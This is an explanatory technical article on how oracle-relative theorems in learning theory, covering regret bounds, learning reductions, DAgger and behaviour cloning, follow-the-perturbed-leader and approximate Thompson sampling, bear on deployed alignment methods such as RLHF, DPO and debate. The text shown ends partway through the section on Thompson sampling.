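# What oracle-relative theoretical guarantees certify about deployed alignment methods

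## What a guarantee with an oracle says

In computer science, an oracle is a subroutine that a theorem assumes will solve a stated problem correctly, without analyzing how. An oracle-relative guarantee is a theorem whose conclusion depends on having such an oracle. Researchers have proved many of these theorems about methods of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Usually, the conclusion is that a learning algorithm will do nearly as well as some ideal, such as the best strategy on a long list or a careful human supervisor, provided it can call on a perfect planner, a perfect fit to data or a perfect judge. Engineers have none of these, so they use gradient descent (a procedure that improves a model through many small corrections), a trained model, or a human rater who may be tired. It then takes some work to find out what the theorem implies for the finished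 system.

### Regret, comparators and convergence

Many of these theorems come from online learning, the study of algorithms that must act while they are still learning. The setting is a game of T rounds. In each round t the learner picks one of N policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions, and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Write π_t for the learner's pick and ℓ_t(π) for the loss of policy π in that round. The learner's regret, as Seldin (2025) defines it in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, is then

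R_T = Σₜ ℓ_t(π_t) − min_π Σₜ ℓ_t(π)

The second sum is the total loss of the comparator, the standard used to judge the learner. Here the comparator is the single policy with the lowest total loss in hindsight. Because regret is the difference between the two sums, it can be low because the learner is good or because the comparator is poor. If the best policy on the list loses 9,000 out of 10,000, a learner with a regret of 186 loses 9,186.

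A guarantee can also compare the agent with a mentor, who need not be optimal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the difference between the mentor's and the agent's expected total rewards when both start from the same state.

Regret is sublinear, written R_T = o(T), when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average regret per round, R_T / T, tends to zero. An algorithm with this property is called "no-regret". The name is slightly misleading because total regret can keep growing forever. For example, if regret is √T, the total rises from 100 after 10,000 rounds to 1,000 after a million, while the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

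A convergence guarantee is a theorem that a training procedure approaches a stated optimum or equilibrium. For a procedure that produces models θ₁, θ₂, … in order to minimize a quantity F, it means that F(θ_t) − min F tends to zero. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, take as the target an ε-equilibrium: a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. If G is the table of the first player's losses, and p and q are the probabilities with which the players choose rows and columns, the conditions are

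pᵀGq ≤ (Gq)_i + ε for every row i, and pᵀGq ≥ (pᵀG)_j − ε for every column j.

Regret and convergence are closely related. For example, Hazan and Koren find an approximate equilibrium by simulating a repeated game in which both players run a low-regret algorithm. A convergence theorem without a rate is much weaker than one with a rate, because a limit does not constrain behaviour in the first million steps.

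### Why theorists assume an oracle

The Hedge algorithm, which *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Freund and Schapire, shows where the need for an oracle comes from. Hedge keeps one weight for each of the N policies. After every round it multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed learning rate, and it picks its next policy at random in proportion to the weights. The proof follows the sum of all the weights. That sum shrinks at a pace tied to the learner's own expected loss, yet it can never fall below the weight of the best policy, so the learner's loss cannot run far ahead of the best policy's. The result, in the form that *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) gives, is

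R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the choice η = √(8 ln N / T) turns the right-hand side into √((T/2) ln N). Little room for improvement remains. If every loss is a fair coin flip, any learner expects to lose T/2, while the luckiest of N policies does better than that by about the same √((T/2) ln N), as Seldin notes, when N and T are large.

For N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 186, or 0.019 per round. If the list instead contains every way of making 100 yes-or-no choices, it has N = 2^100 policies. That list is about 10^27 times as long, but the bound rises only to about 589, or 0.059 per round. The bound on regret therefore grows very slowly with the number of policies.

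Hedge would have to keep 2^100 weights, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a machine that updated a billion billion weights a second would need about 40,000 years for a single round. *An Improved Relaxation for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2023) identifies this computation as the bottleneck for methods that treat each policy as a separate expert. Theorists therefore assume an oracle that takes the record of past losses and returns the best policy, and they analyse only the algorithm around it. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016) counts each oracle call as a single fast step. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it is provably correct and runs fast when calls are counted this way. A common design, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, adds random noise to the record and plays the policy the oracle returns.

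Hazan and Koren prove that even with an oracle, a learner in the worst case needs time of order √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get its average regret below one half. For N = 2^100 that is around 10^15 steps. Positive theorems therefore assume further structure. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) describes earlier results in which the learner knows in advance the set of situations it will face, or in which a small set of situations is enough to tell the policies apart. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026) assumes instead that the situations are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and proves a regret bound that grows as T^(2/3). This is weaker than the √T bound possible without computational limits. At 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is 464 and √T is 100, before constants.

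### The kinds of oracle and their replacements

An offline optimization oracle, the kind in the Hedge example, finds the best choice for a fixed set of data. Hazan and Koren's version returns the exact optimum. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design*, the caller supplies a precision ε and the oracle returns a choice within ε of the best. In practice, stochastic gradient descent replaces the oracle, and the argument for it is empirical. According to *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (2024), such heuristics appear to solve these problems routinely, although the worst cases are intractable.

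Planning is a separate problem, because an agent whose actions change its surroundings has to look ahead. Seldin points out that even when the agent knows the outcome of every action, it still has to compute the best sequence. A planning oracle returns that sequence or policy immediately. "Mentee", the idealized agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), relies on such an oracle to maximize expected future reward over a complete set of weighted beliefs about the world. It hands control to a mentor when it needs to explore. Real agents use a search of limited depth or a policy learned in earlier training.

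A regression oracle fits a function to data. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) requires it to return a predictor whose expected squared error is at most ε, but only if the samples are independent and the true function has a form that the learner's class allows. The second condition is an instance of realizability, the assumption that the truth lies within the class of models the learner searches. In practice, a neural network trained on the available data takes this oracle's place.

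A sampling oracle returns a random draw from a stated distribution. Rohatgi and Foster study one that takes an action and any state the agent has already seen, then samples what happens next. This requires returning to earlier states, which is possible in a simulator but not in the real world. When the distribution is over a language model's own responses, ordinary text generation provides the draws.

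The theory of debate models human judgement as an oracle. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define this oracle as a function that takes a question and returns yes or no. They first assume that it always gives the same answer to a given question, then allow random answers that are independent on each call. They also state what replaces the oracle in practice. During training, paid raters answer the judge's questions, while the debating models rely on their own predictions of what a rater would say. No human answers questions once the system is in use.

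Whether anyone can build these oracles, even in principle, is a question in its own right.

### Four alignment methods

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly under the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process, and Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real objective.

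*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO uses a formula that links each reward function to the language model that would be optimal for it. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, as an ordinary classification problem.

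In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question that is too hard for a person to judge directly, and they narrow the dispute until it depends on a small claim that a person can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a set of debating rules as successful if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the resulting game. This criterion does not cover whether training reaches an equilibrium.

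An agent with a mentor can follow its own judgement in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent can keep both its regret and its number of requests sublinear, even when some mistakes are permanent.

### The conditional and the shortfall

Stripped of detail, the regret theorems share one form:

> If the oracle's output is within ε of correct on every call, and the environment, data and people involved satisfy assumptions A, then after T rounds the algorithm's regret against comparator C is at most B(T, ε).

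Many theorems set ε to zero. A convergence guarantee has the same shape, with distance from the optimum or equilibrium in place of regret.

No deployed system meets the conditions exactly, so it helps to take the distance between the theorem and the system in stages. Let L* be the comparator's total loss in the theorem's model of the world, L₁ the algorithm's loss there with the assumed oracle, and L₂ its loss there with the real replacement. Let L₃ be the loss that developers measure when the system runs in the real world, and H the harm it actually does, so far as one scale can hold both. Then

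H − L* = (L₁ − L*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + (H − L₃).

The brackets are, in order, the proved regret, the oracle's error, the effect of wrong modelling assumptions, and the gap between the measured quantity and safety. The identity holds because the middle terms cancel. The theorem puts an upper bound on the proved regret and, if it allows for ε, on some of the oracle's error. It puts no upper bound on the others, though any of them may be negative, so a system can do better than its theory.

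Even a proved regret bound needs checking. It can be true but vacuous, meaning that it exceeds the worst possible regret. With 2^100 policies and only 30 rounds, for example, the Hedge bound is 32, which is more than any learner can lose. The proof can also be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues report that an earlier version of their main theorem contained an error, which three of them found and fixed by changing a definition. For the 2023 debate paper, the researchers put one of the main theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, which removes most of the worry about errors in that theorem.

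The oracle's error can easily be comparable to the proved regret bound. If a replacement optimizer adds 0.05 to the regret each round, it adds 500 over 10,000 rounds, compared with a proved bound of 589.

More computing power can reduce oracle error, but it does not make modelling assumptions about people or the world true. Rafailov and colleagues assume that human preferences come from a hidden reward score, and that the difference between two responses' scores determines the odds that people prefer one to the other. The mentor theorems assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is nearly as good as asking the mentor again.

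Even if everything else is perfect, low average regret does not guarantee safety. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) observes that sublinear regret permits arbitrarily severe mistakes so long as average regret goes to zero. With losses capped at 1, a single fatal error in 10,000 rounds adds at most 0.0001 to the average.

Someone judging such a theorem can ask the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones irrelevant.

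1. Which oracle, comparator and loss appear in the theorem, and is the bound smaller than the worst possible value?
2. How does an error in the oracle enter the final bound, and how large does it become there?
3. Does the guarantee survive a small oracle error at all?
4. Can anyone build the oracle, at least for the cases that arise in practice?
5. Does the method, as engineers run it, meet the assumptions, and does its measured behaviour agree with the conclusion?
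6. Would low regret against this comparator amount to safe behaviour?
7. Is the theorem's model an inexact description of the real system, or an exact description of a fictional one?
8. Does each step towards the ideal make the real system safer?
9. How have conditional proofs fared in fields that have relied on them for longer, such as cryptography?
10. How much of a safety argument can rest on the theorem, and what evidence has to support the rest?

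## Calculating how the oracle's error reaches the final result

An oracle-relative guarantee is easiest to apply when the theorem already allows for mistakes by the oracle. Reduction-based learning theory consists of such theorems. A reduction turns a hard learning problem into simpler ones, passes these to an oracle, and translates the answers back. *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues, 2005) recommends the approach because it needs no assumptions about where the data come from. The theorems are relative, meaning that if the oracle does well on the problems the reduction creates, the whole system does well on the original problem.

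### Error-limiting reductions

Let D be the distribution of the original examples, and D′ the distribution of the simpler problems that the reduction creates from them. A reduction is error-limiting if, for every D,

loss on D ≤ g(oracle's loss on D′),

where g is a continuous function that never decreases, with g(0) = 0. A perfect oracle then gives a perfect result, and a small enough error does little damage. Some guarantees have no such function, and a tiny oracle error can destroy them.

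The main example in the 2005 paper is Weighted All-Pairs. Suppose a system must choose one of several labels, each with a loss, and the best label's loss is zero. The reduction turns this choice into a yes-or-no question for every pair of labels about whether the first has a lower loss than the second. Questions where a wrong answer matters more get more weight, and a sampling step turns the weighted questions into unweighted ones. The system then picks the label that wins the most comparisons.

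The proof compares two quantities. The weights of all the questions about one example add up to the sum of its costs. For a label of cost k to win, the oracle must give wrong answers to questions with a total weight of at least k/2. If ε is the oracle's error rate on the created questions, the expected cost is therefore at most

2ε × (expected sum of the costs of all labels).

With one correct label and nine wrong labels that each cost 1, the sum is 9. An error rate of ε = 0.02 then gives a bound of 2 × 0.02 × 9 = 0.36, so a system whose oracle errs on 2% of the questions could be wrong on up to 36% of the examples. The bound reaches 1 at ε = 1/18 (about 5.6%), so it guarantees nothing at or above that error rate.

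In this example the true worst case is half the bound. Only the nine contests between the correct label and a wrong one have any weight, and losing a single one can make the system choose wrongly. An adversary that can flip 2% of these contests would do the most damage by flipping one per example, which would ruin 9 × 0.02 = 18% of the examples. The extra factor of 2 in the bound covers less convenient patterns of loss.

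### When the created problem is noisy

Langford points out in *The State of the Reduction* that if the subproblems a reduction creates are inherently hard, a guarantee that good performance on them implies good performance overall is vacuous. Error-correcting output codes, for example, are a reduction that asks whether the correct label lies in various subsets of the labels and picks the label that best fits the answers. With a good code, the final error is at most 4ε. If the data are so noisy that no classifier can get below an error of 0.25 on these questions, the bound is at least 1 even with the best possible oracle.

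A regret transform deals with this by subtracting the unavoidable loss from both sides of the bound. Regret here is measured against the best predictor of any kind, which is stricter than measuring against the best policy on a list, because an oracle whose models are too simple also has regret. Langford and Beygelzimer (2005), in *Sensitive Error Correcting Output Codes*, prove that a binary regret of ε gives a multiclass regret of at most 4√ε, however many classes there are. If the best possible binary error is 0.25 and the oracle achieves 0.26, then ε is 0.01 and the bound is 0.4.

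Because the bound grows with the square root of the binary regret, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.04 requires lowering the binary regret from 0.01 to 0.0001. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé III and colleagues, 2015) derives a similar square root for a simpler reduction, which estimates the probability of each of k labels by least squares and picks the highest. Suppose that the best label is more probable than a rival by Δ. The smallest squared error that lets the rival win puts both estimates at the midpoint of the two true probabilities, so that each is off by Δ/2. The squared errors add up to Δ²/2, which is Δ²/(2k) averaged over the k labels. An average squared-loss regret of ρ therefore permits a final regret of √(2kρ). With ten labels, a ρ of 0.008 allows a final regret of 0.4. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar, 2009) removes the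 square root by using a different construction.

Even an oracle with no regret can produce a bad result if the reduction is only error-limiting. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, and the oracle is asked separately whether each one is correct. No label reaches one half, so the best answer is "no" every time. The system then has to guess at random and is wrong two times in three, while always choosing the first label would be wrong only 52% of the time. This reduction, called one-against-all, has an error bound of (k − 1)ε, where k is the number of labels and ε is the average binary error. Here ε is one third, so the bound is two thirds, which is exactly the system's error rate. Estimating probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers solves the problem. That version also made fewer mistakes in tests on handwritten digits by Beygelzimer, Daumé III and colleagues, and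 *Alternative Machine Learning Reductions Definitions* reports a consistent improvement in practice from error transforms to regret transforms.

Changing the units of cost is a quick way to check any such formula. The abstract of Langford and Beygelzimer also gives a bound of 4√(εZ) for general costs, where Z is the expected sum of costs. Multiplying every cost by 100 doesn't change the binary questions, so ε stays the same. The actual regret rises by a factor of 100 but the bound rises by only a factor of 10, so the formula cannot hold for costs on an arbitrary scale. The 4√ε bound avoids this problem because its costs are always 0 or 1. The Weighted All-Pairs bound also passes the check because both sides scale with the costs.

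Regret is harder to measure than error because nobody knows the loss of the best possible predictor. We can estimate that loss by having more than one expert label each question. If two independent experts disagree on 37.5% of yes-or-no questions, and all the questions are equally noisy, then each expert departs from the majority answer 25% of the time, and no predictor can have an error below 25%.

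### Measuring the error in the right place

In all these results, ε is the oracle's error on the problems that the reduction creates, so a low error on data that engineers already have cannot be used in its place. The table gives the bounds for ten labels and an ε of 0.02.

| Reduction | What ε measures | Bound | At ε = 0.02 | Vacuous from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-against-all | Error on "is it this label?" | 9ε | 0.18 | 0.11 |
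| Error-correcting output codes | Error on "is it in this subset?" | 4ε | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Weighted All-Pairs | Error on "is this label cheaper than that one?" | 18ε | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Sensitive error-correcting output codes | Regret on "does this subset exceed a given share of the total cost?" | 4√ε | 0.57 | 0.063 |

We can't rank the methods by these numbers, because some questions may be much harder for the oracle than others. For example, suppose three classes sit at the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the oracle can only split the line at a single point. It can separate any two classes perfectly, but it can't separate the middle class from the other two. Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows a reduction to create hard problems.

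Their experiments show how large the effect can be, even though the theorem holds with either oracle they used. On the "glass" dataset, the version of Weighted All-Pairs that the proof covers had an average cost of 245 with a boosted naive Bayes classifier as the oracle, compared with 763 for an established cost-sensitive method. With a decision-tree learner as the oracle, its average cost was 722, compared with 197 for another established method. After about a decade of such work, Beygelzimer, Daumé III and colleagues reported that the precise coefficients did not predict which of two reductions would perform better with the same base learner. Error-correcting tournaments have much stronger theory than one-against-all, yet one-against-all often performs better.

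### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a learner tries to match an expert over a task of T steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action in the states the expert visits. Training a language model on written demonstrations is an example. If the trained model disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of those states, a bound on its extra loss follows in three steps.

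1. Until the first disagreement, the learner is in the same states as the expert, so ε applies. The chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is at most Tε.
2. After a disagreement, the learner may reach states that are missing from its training data, where nothing limits its errors. This can cost up to 1 per step, or T in total.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

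*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the extra loss does grow with T² on some problems. For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1,000, which is vacuous because no learner can lose more than that. The loss can still be large, though. If each step carries an independent 0.001 chance of a mistake, and every step from the first mistake onwards adds a loss of 1, the expected loss is about 368.

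Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "Dataset Aggregation"), collects its data differently. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then acts by itself, and the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the learner controls the first t steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u, the extra cost of one wrong action when the expert handles everything afterwards. Getting from a run by the expert to a run by the learner takes T such moves. If ε is the rate of disagreement in the states that the learner itself visits, the total extra cost is therefore at most uTε.

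If u = 1, the bound with the same numbers is 1 instead of 1,000. If repairing a typical mistake adds 10 to the total loss, the bound is 10. If mistakes are permanent, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

This comparison assumes that ε is the same in both formulas, but it may be higher for DAgger because the learner's own states can be more unusual than the expert's and harder to get right. If ε is 0.05 on those states, DAgger's bound for u = 1 is 50. The full theorem also adds a constant to the bound and requires a no-regret learning algorithm and, ignoring logarithmic factors, about uT rounds of training with an expert available throughout. It covers the best policy produced during training, which developers still have to identify, or one they pick at random.

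In the experiments, DAgger's advantage depended on how much the learner's actions affected what it saw next. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart. With cloning, more laps from the human expert didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the car stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where an earlier prediction affects only a small part of the next input, and accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents built on language models.

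### When cloning does better than the old bound

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning need not require far more demonstrations than DAgger on long tasks when it uses the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. Many researchers had taken the quadratic bound to mean that it does. The logarithmic loss penalizes the learner more when the learner gave less probability to the expert's action.

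Their proof looks at whole runs instead of single steps. Let q be the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. The extra cost is at most Rq, where R is the largest possible total reward. If each step can earn up to 1, R is T. Bounding q by Tε, as in the first step above, gives T²ε again. But minimizing the logarithmic loss amounts to fitting the probabilities of entire runs, and this makes q shrink with the number of demonstrations n at a rate that does not depend on T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most

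8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can choose from.

For 2^100 policies, 10,000 demonstrations, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 60 out of a possible 1,000. The older analysis gives about 7,400 before constants. The T²ε bound is still correct, but it uses the average error per step. For a long task, the chance of at least one error in a run is more informative.

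The improvement requires the expert to be deterministic and to belong to the learner's policy class (the realizability assumption). It also requires that the logarithm of the number of policies not grow with T. This is usually reasonable if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, does.

Without these conditions the result is weaker. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² even with only two policies to choose from, and querying the expert during training does not remove this worst case. If every available policy disagrees with the expert in at least a fraction ε₀ of steps, cloning that minimizes the number of disagreements can have a performance loss of order T²ε₀, however much data it has. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi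 and Block, 2025) studies language-model training when no model in the class is exactly right. It compares the learner's error with that of the best model available, and proves that for any objective similar to next-token prediction the ratio can grow at least in proportion to sequence length. For noisy expert feedback, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that learning from fixed demonstrations can depend exponentially on task length, while feedback on the learner's own attempts avoids this.

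Foster and colleagues tested their theory in a setting that satisfies realizability by design, because the expert was a neural network and the imitator had the same architecture. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's regret, with rewards rescaled to a fixed range, did not grow significantly with the length of the run. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert. Human demonstrators are not deterministic, and no one can be sure that a given network can represent what they do, so compounding errors remain a reasonable worry for systems trained on their demonstrations.

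### Does a better bound mean a better algorithm?

*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) tests on a large scale whether theory predicts practical performance. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees a situation, chooses an action and observes only that action's loss. For example, a service might recommend one film to each user. The learner has to balance using what it knows against trying actions that might be better.

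The researchers built their test problems from 533 existing datasets, 525 of them ordinary multiclass problems. In each test, an algorithm chose a label and learned only how good that choice was. The researchers replaced the theory's exact oracles with linear models that received a small update after each example. To compare two algorithms, they counted the datasets on which the first was significantly better and subtracted those on which it was significantly worse.

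RegCB came first. It estimates a range of plausible losses for each action and picks the action whose loss could be lowest. On 330 datasets not used to tune the algorithms, RegCB had a net lead of 7 over Greedy, which never explores on purpose; 26 over Cover-NU, which spreads its choices over a set of good but different policies; and 68 over ε-greedy, which occasionally picks an action at random. Greedy had a net lead of 10 over Cover-NU.

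One would not expect this order from worst-case theory. Greedy can fail arbitrarily badly when exploration is needed, and RegCB's regret can be unbounded if its assumptions about the losses are wrong. The original algorithm behind Cover-NU has an optimal statistical guarantee under weak assumptions, but the practical version explored so inefficiently that the researchers removed its uniform random exploration. They concluded that worst-case robustness made several methods explore too much.

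Details that the bounds do not cover also changed the ranking. Coding losses as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 0 moved Greedy from 10 datasets ahead of Cover-NU to 17 behind. When every algorithm was tuned separately on each dataset, Cover-NU came first, although it had the most settings to tune. Under that tuning and the −1/0 coding, changing how ε-greedy turned its observations into a problem for the oracle made a net difference of up to 155 datasets, compared with 145 for the largest gap between any two of the main algorithms.

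The bake-off favours algorithms that explore little. Of the 525 multiclass datasets, 404 had only two actions, and none of the problems changed over time. Theory can also explain part of Greedy's success, because Greedy has regret guarantees when the situations are varied enough. On some datasets with more actions, Cover-NU clearly beat both Greedy and RegCB. A safety argument may depend on such cases, and then a robust algorithm can be the better choice even if its average performance is worse. But ranking algorithms by their bounds poorly predicts how they perform on typical problems.

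### What to measure, and how failure shows

Someone applying a reduction should first collect a test set from the problems the reduction creates. For an imitation learner, this means letting the learner run and asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches. An error of 0.001 in the expert's states and 0.05 in the learner's own is a clear warning that the first figure is a poor guide to deployment. The error measured on this test set then goes into the formula.

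Developers need to measure the constant u separately. In a simulator, they can force a wrong action, let the expert take over, and record the extra loss. They should look at the largest values as well as the average, since the theorem uses a maximum. They can also double the length of the task. If the learner's extra loss roughly doubles, mistakes are probably recoverable, while a fourfold increase suggests that they compound. This test works only while the loss is far below its maximum, because a learner that already fails on nearly every step can't do much worse.

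A common sign of failure is that the error on existing data keeps falling while the performance of the whole system stays the same. More demonstrations of the same kind will then probably not help, as with the racing car. Another sign is that failures cluster in situations the expert never meets, such as Mario standing right against an obstacle. If the oracle's error stops falling on the created problems, the likely causes are noise in the labels, which no oracle could remove, and a limitation of the model or the reduction. Repeated labels from independent experts can show how much of the error is noise. If little of it is, a larger model or a different reduction may help.

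## Finding out whether a small oracle error destroys the guarantee

The bounds for reductions shrink to zero as the oracle's error does. Other guarantees can fail under any constant error, however small, because their proofs need an exact oracle to rule out the worst case.

### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

Follow-the-leader, the obvious way to use an offline optimization oracle, fails even with two options and an exact oracle. It always plays the option with the lowest total loss so far. Suppose the first option has a loss of 0.5 in round 1 and the second has none. From round 2 on, the options take turns having a loss of 1, starting with the second, so the leader is always the option about to have the loss. After 1,000 rounds, follow-the-leader has a total loss of about 1,000, while each option has a total loss of about 500.

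Follow-the-perturbed-leader repairs this with an idea that James Hannan published in the 1950s. In the version that Kakade, Kalai and Ligett describe in *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms*, the learner adds a random amount between 0 and √t to each total before it calls the oracle in round t. The reasoning has two parts:

1. A learner that could include the coming round in its totals would do about as well as the best fixed option. The noise can mislead it by only about √T overall.
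2. The real learner doesn't know the coming round, but one round changes a total by at most 1. When the noise is spread over a range of √t, such a change alters the winner with a probability of order 1/√t. Over T rounds these probabilities add up to order √T.

Total regret therefore grows like √T, if we ignore the number of options.

The second part fails with an α-approximation oracle, which returns an option whose total loss over past rounds is at most α times the lowest. Many options can meet that condition, and the oracle may switch freely between them. The condition covers only past rounds, but the learner's loss depends on how the chosen option does in the next one.

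Kakade and colleagues give an example, shown here with ten options. For the first 1,000 rounds, every option loses 1 per round. Then option 1 alone loses 1 per round for 1,000 rounds, then option 2 alone, and so on. An oracle with α = 2 is allowed to return the currently losing option every time, because that option's total never exceeds 2,000 and, after the first 1,000 rounds, no total is below 1,000. After 11,000 rounds the learner has lost 11,000, while each fixed option has lost 2,000. The noise is at most about 105, so it doesn't prevent this failure if α is slightly larger, for example 3.

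A more accurate oracle only delays the failure. If the ten options lose in rotation, one per round, their total losses never differ by more than 1. After about a million rounds each total is near 100,000, and 1% of that is 1,000, which is as large as the noise. From then on, an oracle that is always within 1% of the best can return whichever option is about to lose, in which case the learner loses every round while each fixed option loses one round in ten. The same can happen with any constant error above zero if the game lasts long enough. Garber (2017) likewise remarks in *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* that the method needs an approximation factor of roughly 1 + O(T^(−1/2)), which means the oracle must become more accurate as the number of rounds, T, grows.

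The oracles in these examples make the most harmful permitted mistake every time, but the guarantee can also fail with a common algorithm. Kakade and colleagues show this with the standard greedy algorithm for choosing vendors to cover a fixed set of tasks. In their example, following the leader with the greedy algorithm costs at least 0.1 per round, while the best fixed choice among n vendors costs 4/n, or 0.004 with 1,000 vendors. The greedy algorithm's approximation factor is about 8.5 in this case, which would explain a cost of only 0.034.

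Some inexact oracles don't destroy the guarantee. For example, follow-the-perturbed-leader still works if the oracle's solution is within a factor α of the optimal one in every component of the cost, since it then stays within a factor α in the next round, whatever the new costs are.

### What α-regret permits

For general approximation oracles, Kakade and colleagues use a different algorithm and a weaker standard. The α-regret of a learner is

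Σₜ ℓ_t(π_t) − α · min_π Σₜ ℓ_t(π).

The algorithm represents its current choice as a point and moves that point a small step in the direction that lowers the latest loss. It then calls the oracle repeatedly to bring the point back towards the set of options scaled up by α. These calls also find a random mix of real options whose average loss is no higher than the point's. The total α-regret over T rounds grows like √T.

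This takes a lot of computation. Garber calculates that the algorithm can need oracle calls proportional to T in each round. His own algorithm needs about log T calls per round on average, but its α-regret grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, over a million rounds his algorithm needs roughly 14 calls per round instead of a million, but its α-regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Both results assume that the sequence of losses is fixed in advance, so they don't cover an environment that reacts to the learner.

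Suppose that α is 2 and the best policy errs once in 1,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the best policy makes 1,000 errors, and a learner with sublinear α-regret may make 2,000 plus a sublinear term. The learner's ordinary regret can therefore grow linearly, by 1,000 errors per million rounds, however long it runs. A better algorithm may not reduce this rate, because, as Kakade and colleagues point out, if it is computationally hard to approximate the offline problem within a factor better than α, an efficient online algorithm cannot be expected to beat α-regret.

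How much this matters depends on how often the best policy errs. If it never errs, α-regret is the same as ordinary regret. If it errs in half of all rounds, a bound of twice its losses allows an error in every round, so the guarantee is vacuous.

A factor of 2 can also describe either a very good system or a useless one, depending on whether it applies to errors or payoffs. For problems with payoffs, Garber compares the learner with a fraction α of the comparator's total payoff. If the comparator errs once in 1,000 rounds, a learner with α = 1/2 has to match only half of its successes and may fail about 500 times, whereas a learner with twice the comparator's errors fails twice.

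### Sampling from slightly wrong beliefs

Thompson sampling relies on a sampling oracle. In its simplest setting, an agent chooses among several options, called arms, each of which gives random rewards with an unknown mean. The agent keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible means given the rewards so far. In each round it draws one set of means from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest mean in that draw. With exact draws, its regret over T rounds grows like √T under standard assumptions. Exact draws are impractical for complex models, so engineers use approximations such as variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

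Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether regret stays sublinear if the approximation is always close to the posterior. They measured closeness by α-divergence, a family of measures whose parameter α has nothing to do with the approximation factor above. Two members of the family are enough to show the problem. If Π is the posterior and Q the approximation, they are

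- KL(Π, Q), the average of ln(Π/Q) under Π, for α = 1. It is large when Q nearly rules out something that is likely under Π.
- KL(Q, Π), the average of ln(Q/Π) under Q, for α = 0. It is large when something likely under Q is nearly ruled out by Π.

Phan and colleagues construct one failure for each direction. To compare them, suppose arm 1 is better than arm 2 by 0.1 per round and the error is about 0.01 in both cases.

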